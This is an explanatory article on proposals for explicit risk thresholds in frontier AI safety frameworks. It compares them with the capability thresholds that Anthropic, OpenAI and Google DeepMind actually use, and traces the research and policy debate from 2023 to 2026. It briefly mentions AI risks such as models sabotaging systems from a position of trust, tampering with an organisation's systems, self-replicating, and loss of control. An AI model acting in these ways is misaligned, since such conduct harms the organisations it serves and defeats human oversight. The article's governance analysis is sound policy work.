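# Proposals for explicit risk thresholds in frontier AI safety frameworks

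## What risk thresholds and capability thresholds are

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. In late 2026 these include Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google DeepMind's Gemini models. They write software, answer expert questions in biology and carry out long tasks on a computer with little direction. The same abilities could help someone build a weapon or break into a network. Many developers have therefore published a safety framework, a policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from their models. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework.

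METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a frontier safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's running comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In most of these frameworks, the developer names abilities that would make a model dangerous, tests for them, and promises stronger protection once a model has them. Protection means tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) and limits on what users can get the model to do. Nine of the frameworks set conditions for withholding a release, and eight for halting development.

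Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of model ability, set in advance, at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards. Researchers at several institutes want developers to also state a risk threshold, which is the most risk they are willing to accept.

### Risk, and a limit on it

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. A 1 in 100 chance of a thousand deaths and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a million deaths both come to ten expected deaths, yet a government might reasonably tolerate one and refuse the other. A risk threshold is a limit, set in advance, on the acceptable likelihood and severity of harm. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates developers' frameworks, calls this a risk tolerance.

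The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by frontier developers, defines risk thresholds in much the same way. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes them as explicit limits on estimated risk, which typically combine a probability with a measure of harm such as deaths or economic damage. The brief compares them to limits in aviation, where regulators set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

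A risk model is a step-by-step account of how an AI model's abilities could lead to harm, and an analyst can attach probabilities to it. Developers usually call such an account without probabilities a "threat model." Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place.

Frameworks use these terms inconsistently. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a write-up of a workshop with people from AI companies, aviation and the nuclear industry, notes that no universally accepted definitions exist. Meta's "risk thresholds", for example, are capability thresholds, because Meta defines them by how far a model would help someone carry out a given attack. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the phrase "risk thresholds" in a passage about a list of capabilities. A quantitative threshold can also be a capability threshold. Magic and xAI rely heavily on quantitative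 benchmarks, but a benchmark score measures what a model can do, and someone still has to work out how much harm would follow.

### Compute, capability and risk

Researchers at GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, classify thresholds by what the developer has to measure and assign each type a different use.

A compute threshold is a limit on the computation used to train a model. Its main advantage is convenience, since a developer can forecast the figure before training starts and doesn't need to test the finished model. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets one at 10^25 arithmetic operations. But training compute is a very imperfect proxy for risk, because models trained with the same amount of compute can have very different capabilities. GovAI's researchers would use it only as a first filter, to pick out the models that deserve closer scrutiny.

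Capabilities are more closely linked to harm. They are also easier to evaluate than risk, because a developer can test the model on a set of tasks. In this scheme, once a model reaches a capability threshold, the developer may need more safeguards before a high-stakes step such as release. Capability is still a proxy, because how much harm an ability leads to also depends on who has access to the model, how many of them intend harm, and what obstacles they face.

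A risk threshold applies directly to the risk of harm, which is what people care about. In principle, that makes it the best test of whether a model is safe enough, but the risk is hard to measure. The Frontier Model Forum says risk thresholds have the most direct link to effects on society but calls them "currently challenging to implement", because general-purpose models have so many uses that reliable estimates are hard to produce. Aviation regulators can count failures over many millions of flight hours, but nobody has a comparable record of catastrophes caused by AI.

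### One danger, written two ways

Take the danger that a model helps someone with modest training carry out a biological attack. As a capability threshold, the limit might read:

> If the model can significantly help a person with an undergraduate science degree make and release a dangerous pathogen, the developer must apply stronger safeguards before releasing the model.

Real policies contain similar thresholds. Anthropic has one for models that could significantly help people with that level of training with chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. OpenAI's counterpart, which *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reproduces, covers models that could give novices meaningful help beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide.

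As a risk threshold, with figures invented for illustration, the limit might read:

> Any increase the model causes in the yearly chance of a biological attack with more than 1,000 deaths must stay below 1 in 10,000.

This risk threshold commits the developer to a size of harm, a probability, a period and a baseline. The baseline makes it a limit on marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds to what was there before. Readers can dispute the 1 in 10,000 figure as too lax or too strict. They can learn from the capability threshold which ability worries the developer, but not how many deaths the developer has in mind or what chance of them it would accept.

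The two limits also call for different work. To check the capability version, a developer can give novices a set of laboratory planning tasks, half of them with the model's help and half without, and compare how they do. The risk version needs a risk model. Here is a crude one, again with invented figures. Suppose that 20 small groups a year would attempt such an attack and would turn to the model. Suppose that its full help raises each group's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%, a gain of 0.002. If *s* is the share of groups that get past the safeguards, the number of extra attacks to expect each year is

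20 × *s* × 0.002

and for numbers this small, that is nearly the same as the probability of at least one.

| Share of groups that get past the safeguards | Extra attacks expected per year | Compared with the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% (no safeguards) | 0.04, or 1 in 25 | 400 times the limit |
| 5% | 0.002, or 1 in 500 | 20 times the limit |
| 0.25% | 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000 | at the limit |

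The model's abilities are the same in every row, so the capability threshold requires stronger safeguards in every row. The developer has to determine some other way whether a safeguard that stops 95% of the groups is strong enough. With the risk threshold, the developer can work backwards to find that the safeguards may let through no more than one group in 400. SaferAI builds its method on this step, turning a tolerance for risk into measurable targets for safeguards. If the number of groups doubles, the limit falls to one in 800, even though the model has not changed.

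The risk estimate depends on uncertain inputs. Nobody knows how many groups would try, and trials with novices give only a rough idea of how much a model helps. If each of the three numbers were three times too low, the true risk would be 27 times the estimate, and a model whose estimated risk was one-twentieth of the limit would actually exceed it. The capability threshold avoids this calculation, but only because it ignores the number of attackers and the strength of the safeguards.

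### The Seoul commitments

In the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), developers have already promised to name limits of some kind. The British and South Korean governments announced this voluntary text on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies agreed to it at the summit, and four more had joined by December 2025.

*Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, by the law firm Freshfields, describes the companies' commitments. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework with the thresholds at which it would deem a risk "intolerable" unless mitigated, and to explain how it would avoid crossing them. It would not develop or deploy a model if mitigations could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The details were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

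The commitments let a company define the threshold for "intolerable" risk by model capabilities, by estimates of risk, or by other factors, such as the safeguards in place. A company can therefore keep its promise to set a threshold without publishing a probability or a number of deaths.

Governments were no more definite. At the close of the same summit, 27 nations agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* says this includes agreeing when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks without mitigation, which describes a capability threshold.

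Later rules put more emphasis on capabilities. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must define risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, and can choose to add estimates of risk. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to judge whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use

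All three chose capability thresholds, though each framework also has language about risk.

Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, has been in effect since July 2026 and has four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and the other for novel ones. The third covers AI systems that could carry out sabotage from a position of trust, and the fourth covers systems that could automate research. Since rewriting the policy in February 2026, Anthropic has presented the full safeguards for each threshold as a recommendation to the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

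The policy contains parts of a risk threshold. For novel weapons, Anthropic specifies a severity (events comparable to COVID-19 or worse) but no likelihood. For known weapons, a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. This is a limit on marginal risk, but the policy does not quantify "significantly".

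The research threshold does contain a number. Anthropic counts it as met if, among other conditions, it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the company told investors it had met this threshold, based on its expectations for future models. Doubling measures how fast capabilities grow, but the threshold includes no figure for how likely a catastrophe becomes at that speed.

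Anthropic assesses residual risk in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. For each threat, it analyses the "leftover risk" after mitigations and explains whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic (2026) said when it introduced these reports that they would "quantify risk", but the rating that drew notice in August 2026 was verbal. Anthropic raised its assessment of one group of hazards, including models that tamper with an organisation's systems, from "very low" to "low", according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). A verbal rating can still be useful for tracking changes in risk, but it does not set a limit on risk.

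OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of capability threshold, High and Critical. A High capability significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, while a Critical one opens a new route without precedent. Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, and at Critical the same condition applies during development. OpenAI says it also evaluates the residual risk, meaning how likely severe harm is in actual use with safeguards taken into account, but the framework gives no figure for how low that risk must be.

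On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated Astra as its first model to reach the Critical threshold, in cybersecurity, which required stronger safeguards. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had said that it was rewriting its framework, most of which dates from 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

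Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In version 3.0 of its framework, the company set them by tracing the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and asking what minimum set of abilities a model would need for each. This is a form of risk modelling, but it doesn't use probabilities. The level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is worded more like a risk threshold than anything else in the three frameworks. A model reaches it when the help it gives to actors with low to medium resources results in additional "expected harm at severe scale", compared with a baseline of a world without generative AI. Expected harm is likelihood multiplied by severity, but Google DeepMind attaches no number to it.

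## Who has argued for risk thresholds, 2023 to 2026

METR set out the idea of a safety framework in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* on 26 September 2023. METR saw adopting one as a first step that willing companies could take on their own, but expected voluntary commitments to be too weak to contain the risks.

On 27 October 2023, days before its AI Safety Summit, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a list of suggested practices for developers. One was to specify "risk thresholds" in advance to limit the level of risk they accept. The government pointed out that criteria for accepting risk are standard in many other fields. Leading developers published their safety policies the same day, as the British technology secretary had asked them to, according to the government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*.

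The British version combined risk thresholds with capability thresholds. A developer might resolve not to release a system that significantly raised the risk of cyberattacks or fraud. It would then link that limit to dangerous capabilities, and to observations specific enough that different observers would agree on whether a model had crossed the limit. Developers could use probability estimates, among other methods, and the government stressed that it was not requiring any of this.

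In the same month, Siméon Campos of SaferAI published a criticism of responsible scaling policies, as people then called the frameworks. He argued that they were poor risk management and that their name was misleading policymakers.

### The institutions and what they borrowed

Leonie Koessler began reviewing risk assessment techniques on a GovAI fellowship in early 2023, before any developer had a framework. The resulting paper, *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023), came out that July. Koessler and Schuett picked ten techniques used in finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They started from an international standard, IEC 31010, and left out techniques that deal only with business risks or hardware reliability. They wanted techniques that could handle unlikely but very harmful events.

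One of Koessler and Schuett's strongest recommendations was the Delphi technique, a procedure for collecting and combining expert forecasts. Another was the risk matrix, a grid that ranks risks by likelihood and consequence. A company that uses such a grid has to decide which cells it will tolerate, and that decision sets a rough risk threshold. Koessler and Schuett expected risk managers in other industries to find all ten techniques obvious. They considered this a merit because they wanted to make sure AI companies knew what was ordinary practice elsewhere.

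A year later the two of them and Markus Anderljung wrote GovAI's main paper on the subject, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), which shares its title with the OECD's workshop write-up. They looked at how regulators set limits in aviation, nuclear power, spaceflight, shipping and the handling of hazardous materials. They found no good general guidance on how to define a threshold, and only passing discussion of how to do so for AI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for example, had recommended that companies define "risk tolerances" but said little about how. The distinction between compute, capability and risk thresholds comes from this paper.

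In *Responsible Scaling*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, compared Anthropic's original policy with the British guidance. It recommended verifiable risk thresholds, informed by the limits that other industries set on accidents with many deaths. IAPS also wanted a government body or the Frontier Model Forum to standardise how companies put such thresholds into practice.

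Researchers at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity worked mostly through American standards. In 2017, Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum had used fault trees, engineering diagrams that trace a failure back to its possible causes, to analyse how a superintelligent system might take over. In 2023, Barrett and other colleagues wrote a detailed guide to applying NIST's risk management framework to large language models. A Berkeley team led by Deepika Raman published recommendations for thresholds of "intolerable" risk in 2025.

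SaferAI set out to rate developers' frameworks and to write a better one. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, complained that developers' policies generally did not build on the risk management literature or even refer to it. Their framework draws on the GovAI review, the Berkeley guide, the British guidance and the IAPS comparison. They took probabilistic risk assessment from aviation and nuclear power. In this method, analysts combine fault trees with event trees, which are diagrams that follow an initial event forward to its possible consequences. Later in 2025, a SaferAI team used related methods to build nine quantitative models of AI-enabled cyberattacks.

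The OECD acted mainly as a convener, through its workshop on risk thresholds.

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., October 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford, compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards. These included ISO 31000 on general risk management, ISO/IEC 23894, which adapts it to AI, and ISO 14971 on medical devices. The paper's 23 authors included staff of SaferAI, the AI Standards Hub and the Standards Council of Canada.

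They found that the frameworks often don't explicitly state what the company means by risk, why it chose its thresholds, or how a test result translates into severity and likelihood. They recommended that future standards require developers to justify their thresholds and connect them to risk, so that outsiders can compare tiers.

The comparison also exposed weaknesses in the standards. The existing AI standards predate general-purpose models, and ISO reviews its standards only every five years. The general risk standards include little or nothing on outside testing of models or reporting of serious incidents, which some of the frameworks provide for. The comparison therefore supports borrowing the standards' disciplined approach to criteria, but not replacing the frameworks with the standards in their current form.

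### The open problems of February 2026

Four months later, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) published the fullest statement of this group's position, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. The paper lists the unsolved problems at each stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation. Its 29 authors include a few independent researchers and come from 16 named institutions, among them Oxford, SaferAI, Berkeley, MIT, Stanford and Concordia AI, but not GovAI or IAPS. The paper states that authorship does not imply endorsement of every part, so it is better evidence that the authors agree on the problems than that they have a joint programme.

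Proponents of risk thresholds agree that a capability threshold is only a proxy for risk. If the threshold isn't linked to a particular harm, a developer finds it harder to justify how strong a safeguard should be.

The authors also found that developers use thresholds inconsistently. Meta uses its thresholds to decide when to stop a release or halt development, while Anthropic and OpenAI use theirs to decide which safeguards to add. Developers often leave no safety margin for weak tests or for safeguards that users get around. The authors think consistent criteria, like those in aviation, would help outsiders understand these decisions.

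Ziosi and colleagues sort open problems by the kind of obstacle involved: experts disagree about the science, frontier AI fits badly with established risk management, or people agree on what to do but have not done it. They put the central question here, how to define acceptable risk in a way that is tied to actual harms, in the second group. This is a notable concession from researchers who favour borrowing from other industries, because the question would belong in the third group if the only difficulty were that AI companies had neglected established methods.

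Several of the difficulties they describe bear directly on risk thresholds:

- **Baselines.** Developers measure marginal risk against different things: human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. If each company compares its new model with the latest one on the market, every release can look like a small step while the total risk keeps rising.
- **Risk models.** Researchers do not agree on how to make a risk model comprehensive when its parts interact and the historical record is thin. Loss of control has no relevant record at all.
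- **Safeguards.** Many safeguards for AI are so new that nobody has a long record of how well they work in actual use, so estimates of residual risk inherit that uncertainty.
- **Harms that resist counting.** Discrimination and violations of human rights are hard to express as a likelihood and a severity, and some researchers doubt that the attempt makes sense.
- **Costs and benefits.** Cost-benefit analysis is a common way to choose between options, but it works badly when uncertainty is high and much of the harm falls outside what anyone can price.

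The paper proposes no solutions, but it lists who should work on each problem. For defining acceptable risk, it lists developers, standards bodies, researchers and affected members of the public. It omits regulators, although Campos and colleagues, like Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, consider them the proper authority to set the limit. It does include regulators among those who should get companies to apply their criteria consistently. The group agrees that someone should state how much risk is acceptable, but not on who should do it.

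### Europe, standards and California

In 2024 the European Commission made two of these researchers, Anderljung and Marta Ziosi, vice-chairs of working groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Ziosi was lead author on both Oxford papers. The final code came out in July 2025.

The code includes some of the group's ideas. According to Ziosi and colleagues, it refers to risk modelling and asks companies to build a safety margin into their criteria for accepting risk. Companies must express their risk estimates in a definite form, such as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution. One of the code's examples pairs a percentage range for likelihood with a range of damage in euros, which is the format a quantitative risk threshold would need. The code allows such a threshold but does not require one, because a company can also satisfy it with words such as "moderate".

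The group's influence on standards is harder to see so far. The Oxford comparison makes recommendations to the people who will write future standards for frontier AI, and some of its authors work for standards organisations, but the recommendations are still proposals.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) instead proposed an approach it called "trust but verify", and California adopted a version of it later that year in Senate Bill 53. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies check their claims. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that DeepSeek's latest models fell below this compute threshold, even though US government testing had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models. From 2027, the California Department of Technology must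 report each year on whether to change the threshold.

This scheme does not require a company to state the maximum probability of catastrophe it would accept. The law does set a severity level, defining a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A developer that added a maximum probability to that definition would have most of a risk threshold.

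Many decisions about how California's law will work in practice are still open. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment on 10 November 2026, discusses which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort reports of AI incidents. Singer, Bateman and colleagues expect the answers to matter elsewhere, because New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The writing group included people from Oxford, Berkeley and GovAI, and GovAI lists the report among its publications. One contributor, Michael Chen, has since moved from Oxford to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports under the law. The group's proposal for an explicit limit on risk has so far had less influence in California than its members have.

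### Shared people and ties to developers

The institutions are formally separate, but the same names keep turning up.

| Person | Institution | Work with the others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Siméon Campos | SaferAI | Co-author of the Oxford comparison |
| Malcolm Murray | SaferAI | Gave input on GovAI's 2024 paper; co-author of the open-problems paper |
| Anthony Barrett | UC Berkeley | Gave input on GovAI's 2024 paper |
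| Bill Anderson-Samways | IAPS | Gave input on GovAI's 2024 paper |
| Nada Madkour | UC Berkeley | Co-author of the open-problems paper and the Carnegie report |
| Marta Ziosi | Oxford, later the Ada Lovelace Institute | Lead author of both Oxford papers; co-author of the Carnegie report; vice-chair for the EU code |

SaferAI, Berkeley and Oxford all say that thresholds should refer to likelihood and severity, but because of this overlap their agreement counts for less than three independent judgments would. They cite the same few papers and the same examples from aviation and nuclear power. But they took the basic point from fields that have used it for decades, so it does not depend on their having reached it separately.

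Some contributors to this work have known ties to developers. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung declared that one author's spouse held equity in a frontier AI company, which they did not name. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on it, has since joined OpenAI. Two of the report's other writers, Stephen Clare and Alasdair Phillips-Robins, have moved to Coefficient Giving, which funds work on AI safety.

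The equity is the tie most relevant to the argument, because GovAI advises companies to keep relying mainly on capability thresholds for now, which developers also prefer. GovAI's stated reason is that estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. The open-problems paper is more critical of capability thresholds but describes many of the same weaknesses in the estimates.

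## The charge that capability thresholds lack a stated justification

The critics of capability thresholds have no quarrel with testing models for dangerous abilities. They object that a developer picks an ability as its limit without explaining how much risk it is prepared to accept. Their argument has four premises:

1. A developer that releases a model accepts some risk of harm, whatever kind of threshold it uses.
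2. Its safety framework does not state how much.
3. Without that information, people outside the company cannot judge whether the risk is too high.
4. Without it, they also cannot see when the company starts to accept more.

Most of the people who would be harmed are outside the company, so they have a fair claim to know both things. The critics conclude that developers should state a limit on risk.

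### Campos's criticism of 2023

Siméon Campos made this case in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (Campos, 2023), five weeks after Anthropic published its first policy. He started from the principle that a company must show that its risks are below an acceptable level, which it cannot do until it has defined that level. Anthropic and METR (then called ARC Evals) had instead defined dangerous capabilities, which Campos regarded as symptoms of a risk.

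One of Campos's examples was a claim in Anthropic's policy that a model at ASL-3, the third of its safety levels, would pose no threat of escaping and copying itself, partly because it was "unlikely to be able to persist in the real world". Campos asked whether "unlikely" meant 1 in 10, 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. He found 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 alarming, and doubted that Anthropic's staff could demonstrate a probability below 1 in 1,000.

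Campos also questioned a threshold METR had proposed for biological weapons, which a model would reach if it made most people with a life sciences degree as effective at developing such weapons as specialists with PhDs. He asked why the threshold was set at most of these people, and whether it would be fine if only 10% could do it. He thought nobody could answer without a criterion such as "0.1% chance of killing >1% of humans".

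Campos also argued that stating a likelihood makes a commitment falsifiable, which is only partly right. If a company calls an event unlikely and it happens, nobody can tell whether the company was careless or unlucky. If the company had put the chance at 1 in 1,000, the event would be strong evidence that the estimate was bad. But catastrophes are rare, so a few years without one barely test the estimate. Forecasters and researchers Campos consulted informally put the yearly chance of extinction from an ASL-3 system above 1%, and as high as 5%. Even at 5%, the chance of two years passing without extinction is about 90%.

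Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied to Campos the next day. He agreed that the existing policies were insufficient but thought the real disagreement was over whether enacting them would make better regulation easier to pass later. He expected that it would. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* makes the related argument that even preliminary policies create urgency around important protections, and make a pause more likely if a developer cannot put those protections in place in time. A threshold can be useful in these ways even if nobody has justified where it is set.

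### Whether there is a level to state

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue that companies "necessarily accept some level of risk" when they make decisions such as releasing a model. In their example, a company might be accepting a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon using the model's instructions.

Every model release carries some risk, whether or not anyone has estimated it, but a developer can release a model without having a figure for acceptable risk in mind. Critics who ask a developer to state its limit may be asking it to form a view for the first time.

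Anthropic's earlier policies implied a limit on risk but did not say what level was acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a commitment to safeguards that "keep risks below acceptable levels", and Williams and Freund describe the older versions in the same terms in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Other developers have been no more specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every developer below 25% for defining its risk tolerance.

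Anthropic dropped the promise in its 2026 rewrite. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that the combined risk from all developers is what matters to society, and that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful ones might set the pace. Anthropic now judges whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. A company that decides this way may have no fixed risk limit, because it could accept more risk from a more useful model. Outsiders would then need to know how much risk the company sees and how much it values the benefits.

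### What outsiders can judge

SaferAI's later framework contains a milder version of the charge. Campos and colleagues write that developers implicitly set a risk tolerance when they choose their safeguards, but in a way that is "illegible to most third-parties". This is milder because an illegible tolerance may still be possible to work out.

In 2023 Campos had proposed a way to do that. An independent body would select forecasters, risk managers and AI experts to estimate the yearly chance that a particular state steals an ASL-3 model, and then the chance that the stolen model leaks or helps someone build a biological weapon. They would also estimate the chance of a catastrophe before Anthropic's tests for the next safety level gave a warning. Publishing the method and most of the results would show roughly how much risk Anthropic's safeguards left in place. Campos noted that the group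 would benefit from inside information about the model and the company's procedures, so the exercise would work best with the developer's help.

Vague capability thresholds make such estimates harder. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), developers often leave unclear whether they are assessing the model's ability alone or what a particular kind of user could do with it. A model that cannot help a novice attack a well-defended network might still help an expert do it, and a developer that tests only with novices will underestimate the danger. But a developer could fix this by specifying the kind of user in its capability threshold, without estimating risk.

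An outside estimate also applies only to the models and safeguards a company already has. Even with better wording, it could not show how much more risk the company would accept from its next model, which is what a stated limit is for.

### Whether outsiders can see it loosen

In October 2024 Henry Papadatos of SaferAI objected that the second version of Anthropic's policy was weaker and vaguer than the first. Anthropic had originally defined early signs of self-replication as a 50% success rate on a list of tasks. The new threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, or to speed up AI development dramatically. Anthropic had also replaced many specific safeguards with objectives, and promised to show later that it had met them. Papadatos thought the company was asking the public to trust it, and that it could now change its standards more easily. He had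 expected the policy to become more specific as Anthropic gained experience.

The original threshold was less firm than Papadatos implied. Anthropic described the tasks as placeholders and had replaced them in its testing before it revised the policy. It said its first year had taught it to build in more flexibility. In addition, the 50% figure measured ability and set no limit on risk.

Papadatos noticed the change because both versions were public. It is therefore too strong to claim that outsiders cannot see a policy loosen. What they cannot easily see is how much more risk the company accepts as a result, as the history of this one threshold shows:

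| Version of Anthropic's policy | Threshold for autonomy and AI research |
| --- | --- |
| 1.0, September 2023 | Early signs of self-replication, with 50% success on listed tasks |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Doing all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, or raising effective scaling to about 1,000-fold a year |
| 2.1, March 2025 | The two conditions in version 2.0 become separate thresholds with separate safeguards |
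| 3.0, February 2026 | Fitting two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or doubling the rate of AI progress |

"Effective scaling" combines growth in computing power with gains in algorithmic efficiency. To illustrate a doubling in the pace of progress, Anthropic supposes that a normal year brings a ninefold gain, so two years' progress in one would be an 81-fold gain. On that assumption, the 1,000-fold figure of 2024 amounted to slightly more than three years' progress in one. The condition for acceleration is therefore stricter now, because slower progress is enough to meet it. But since February 2026, Anthropic has no longer promised to apply the full safeguards unilaterally. The stricter condition points towards less risk and the weaker commitment towards more, but without a common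 measure, readers cannot tell from the text which effect is larger.

The same difficulty arose in May 2025, when Anthropic revised its ASL-3 security standard. The standard had always excluded the most sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and called the revision minor. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* calls the exclusion dubious, since outsiders can often hack an insider and gain the same access. It also points out that the change came just before Anthropic had to meet the standard, "presumably because Anthropic couldn't meet the old standard". That explanation is unconfirmed, but if Anthropic had stated the chance of theft it would accept, it could have shown whether the revised standard still kept the risk within that limit.

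Keeping records of changes solves part of the problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, observers struggle to tell legitimate adaptation from weakened commitments. Anthropic publishes a log and marked-up copies of most revisions, which outsiders used to find the change to the insider rule.

A log doesn't help when a threshold loosens without being edited, which can happen when developers measure marginal risk against the latest models on the market. Fixing the baseline prevents this, and it doesn't require a risk threshold either. Anthropic uses a fixed baseline for novel weapons, comparing its models with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

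### Possible harm and likely harm

In 2024, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of GovAI made a different criticism, that developers seemed to ask mostly whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and to neglect how likely that harm was. They pointed out that this can make a threshold too strict. A model may be able to help with an attack, but the people who would misuse it may have no access to it, or society may have strengthened its defences.

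The same neglect can make a threshold too lax. If the invented biological example earlier had 200 groups instead of 20, there would be ten times as many extra attacks, but the capability threshold would stay the same.

This criticism is more useful to a developer than the complaint about secrecy because it gives the developer a self-interested reason to estimate risk. A developer that ignores how likely harm is may pay for unnecessary safeguards and withhold a model that would have done more good than harm.

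### GovAI's five arguments for a stated limit

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung give five arguments for risk thresholds and put most weight on the thresholds' direct link to harm. A company that monitors the wrong capability can restrict a harmless model or release a harmful one. A limit on the likelihood and severity of harm avoids this mistake, although the company's estimate of the risk can still be wrong.

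Another argument for risk thresholds is consistency. If a company measures cyberattacks and biological attacks in the same unit, such as expected deaths, it can hold both to the same limit. If it sets capability thresholds one domain at a time, it may unintentionally accept far more risk from persuasion than from autonomy. But GovAI's researchers concede that a company could get this benefit from risk estimates alone, by using them to direct its safety budget, so consistency is a weak argument for setting a limit. A limit is still needed to control total risk, because a company could divide its safety budget consistently and still accept too much of every risk.

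They also argue that a limit makes companies act on their estimates, because an estimate above the limit calls for a response. Without a limit, a company can commission an estimate, file it and release the model anyway. They weaken this argument by advising that, until estimates become more reliable, risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. A company that treats the limit as one consideration among several can still set the estimate aside.

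The argument about excuses is stronger. A company with a finished model and a competitor close behind has a strong incentive to decide that the model's risk is acceptable. That is harder to do if it set the limit beforehand. For a danger that already exists without AI, such as cyberattacks on infrastructure, the company first has to estimate the existing risk, but it can still decide what increase to allow before it knows how much its own model adds. It is then tempted to underestimate the model's contribution, which is one of the main practical objections to risk thresholds.

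A limit chosen in advance also fails if the company has left itself an exception. Campos criticized what he called the "white knight clause" in METR's proposal, which let a company keep developing a dangerous system if it believed that less careful competitors would otherwise pose a greater danger. Anthropic had adopted a weaker version of the clause. Campos objected that no company thinks of itself as the bad one. A numerical limit with the same clause would allow the same exception.

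Finally, GovAI argues that a limit on risk leaves companies free to choose their safeguards. A regulator would not have to prescribe measures that may soon be out of date, and companies would have a reason to find cheaper or more effective ones. But the regulator would have to check each company's risk estimates and perhaps make its own. Other kinds of rule also offer this freedom. Anthropic now recommends that developers make a strong argument that their safeguards are adequate, which leaves the choice largely open without setting any figure for risk.

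### Justifying a threshold by expert threat analysis

The most direct reply to the charge is that experts can justify a threshold by analysing the threat, without giving a probability. For its threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons, for example, Anthropic identifies scarce expertise as the main barrier to developing them. A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes would normally have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred specialists in the world. A model reaches the threshold when it can take that specialist's place.

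This counts as a justification because it explains why the threshold lies at this ability and not another, an explanation Campos found missing from METR's limit. A biologist can also dispute it, for example by arguing that laboratory work is a greater obstacle than knowledge. It takes some account of likelihood too, because Anthropic considers only the kinds of team that could realistically exist.

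Threat analysis identifies the point at which the danger rises, but not how much danger is acceptable once safeguards are in place. Anthropic does not define "significantly more likely", so two experts could accept the whole analysis and still disagree about whether a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500 is significant. The analysis therefore provides a justification for the choice of capability, but not for the strength of the safeguards.

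Anthropic acknowledges that people may have very different ideas of what a good risk assessment is. It would like third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate, and is working towards having outside reviewers comment publicly on its Risk Reports, including on the overall level of risk. Reviewers with access to nearly all the evidence could judge far more than the public can. But unless they share a limit on acceptable risk, each will have to apply their own.

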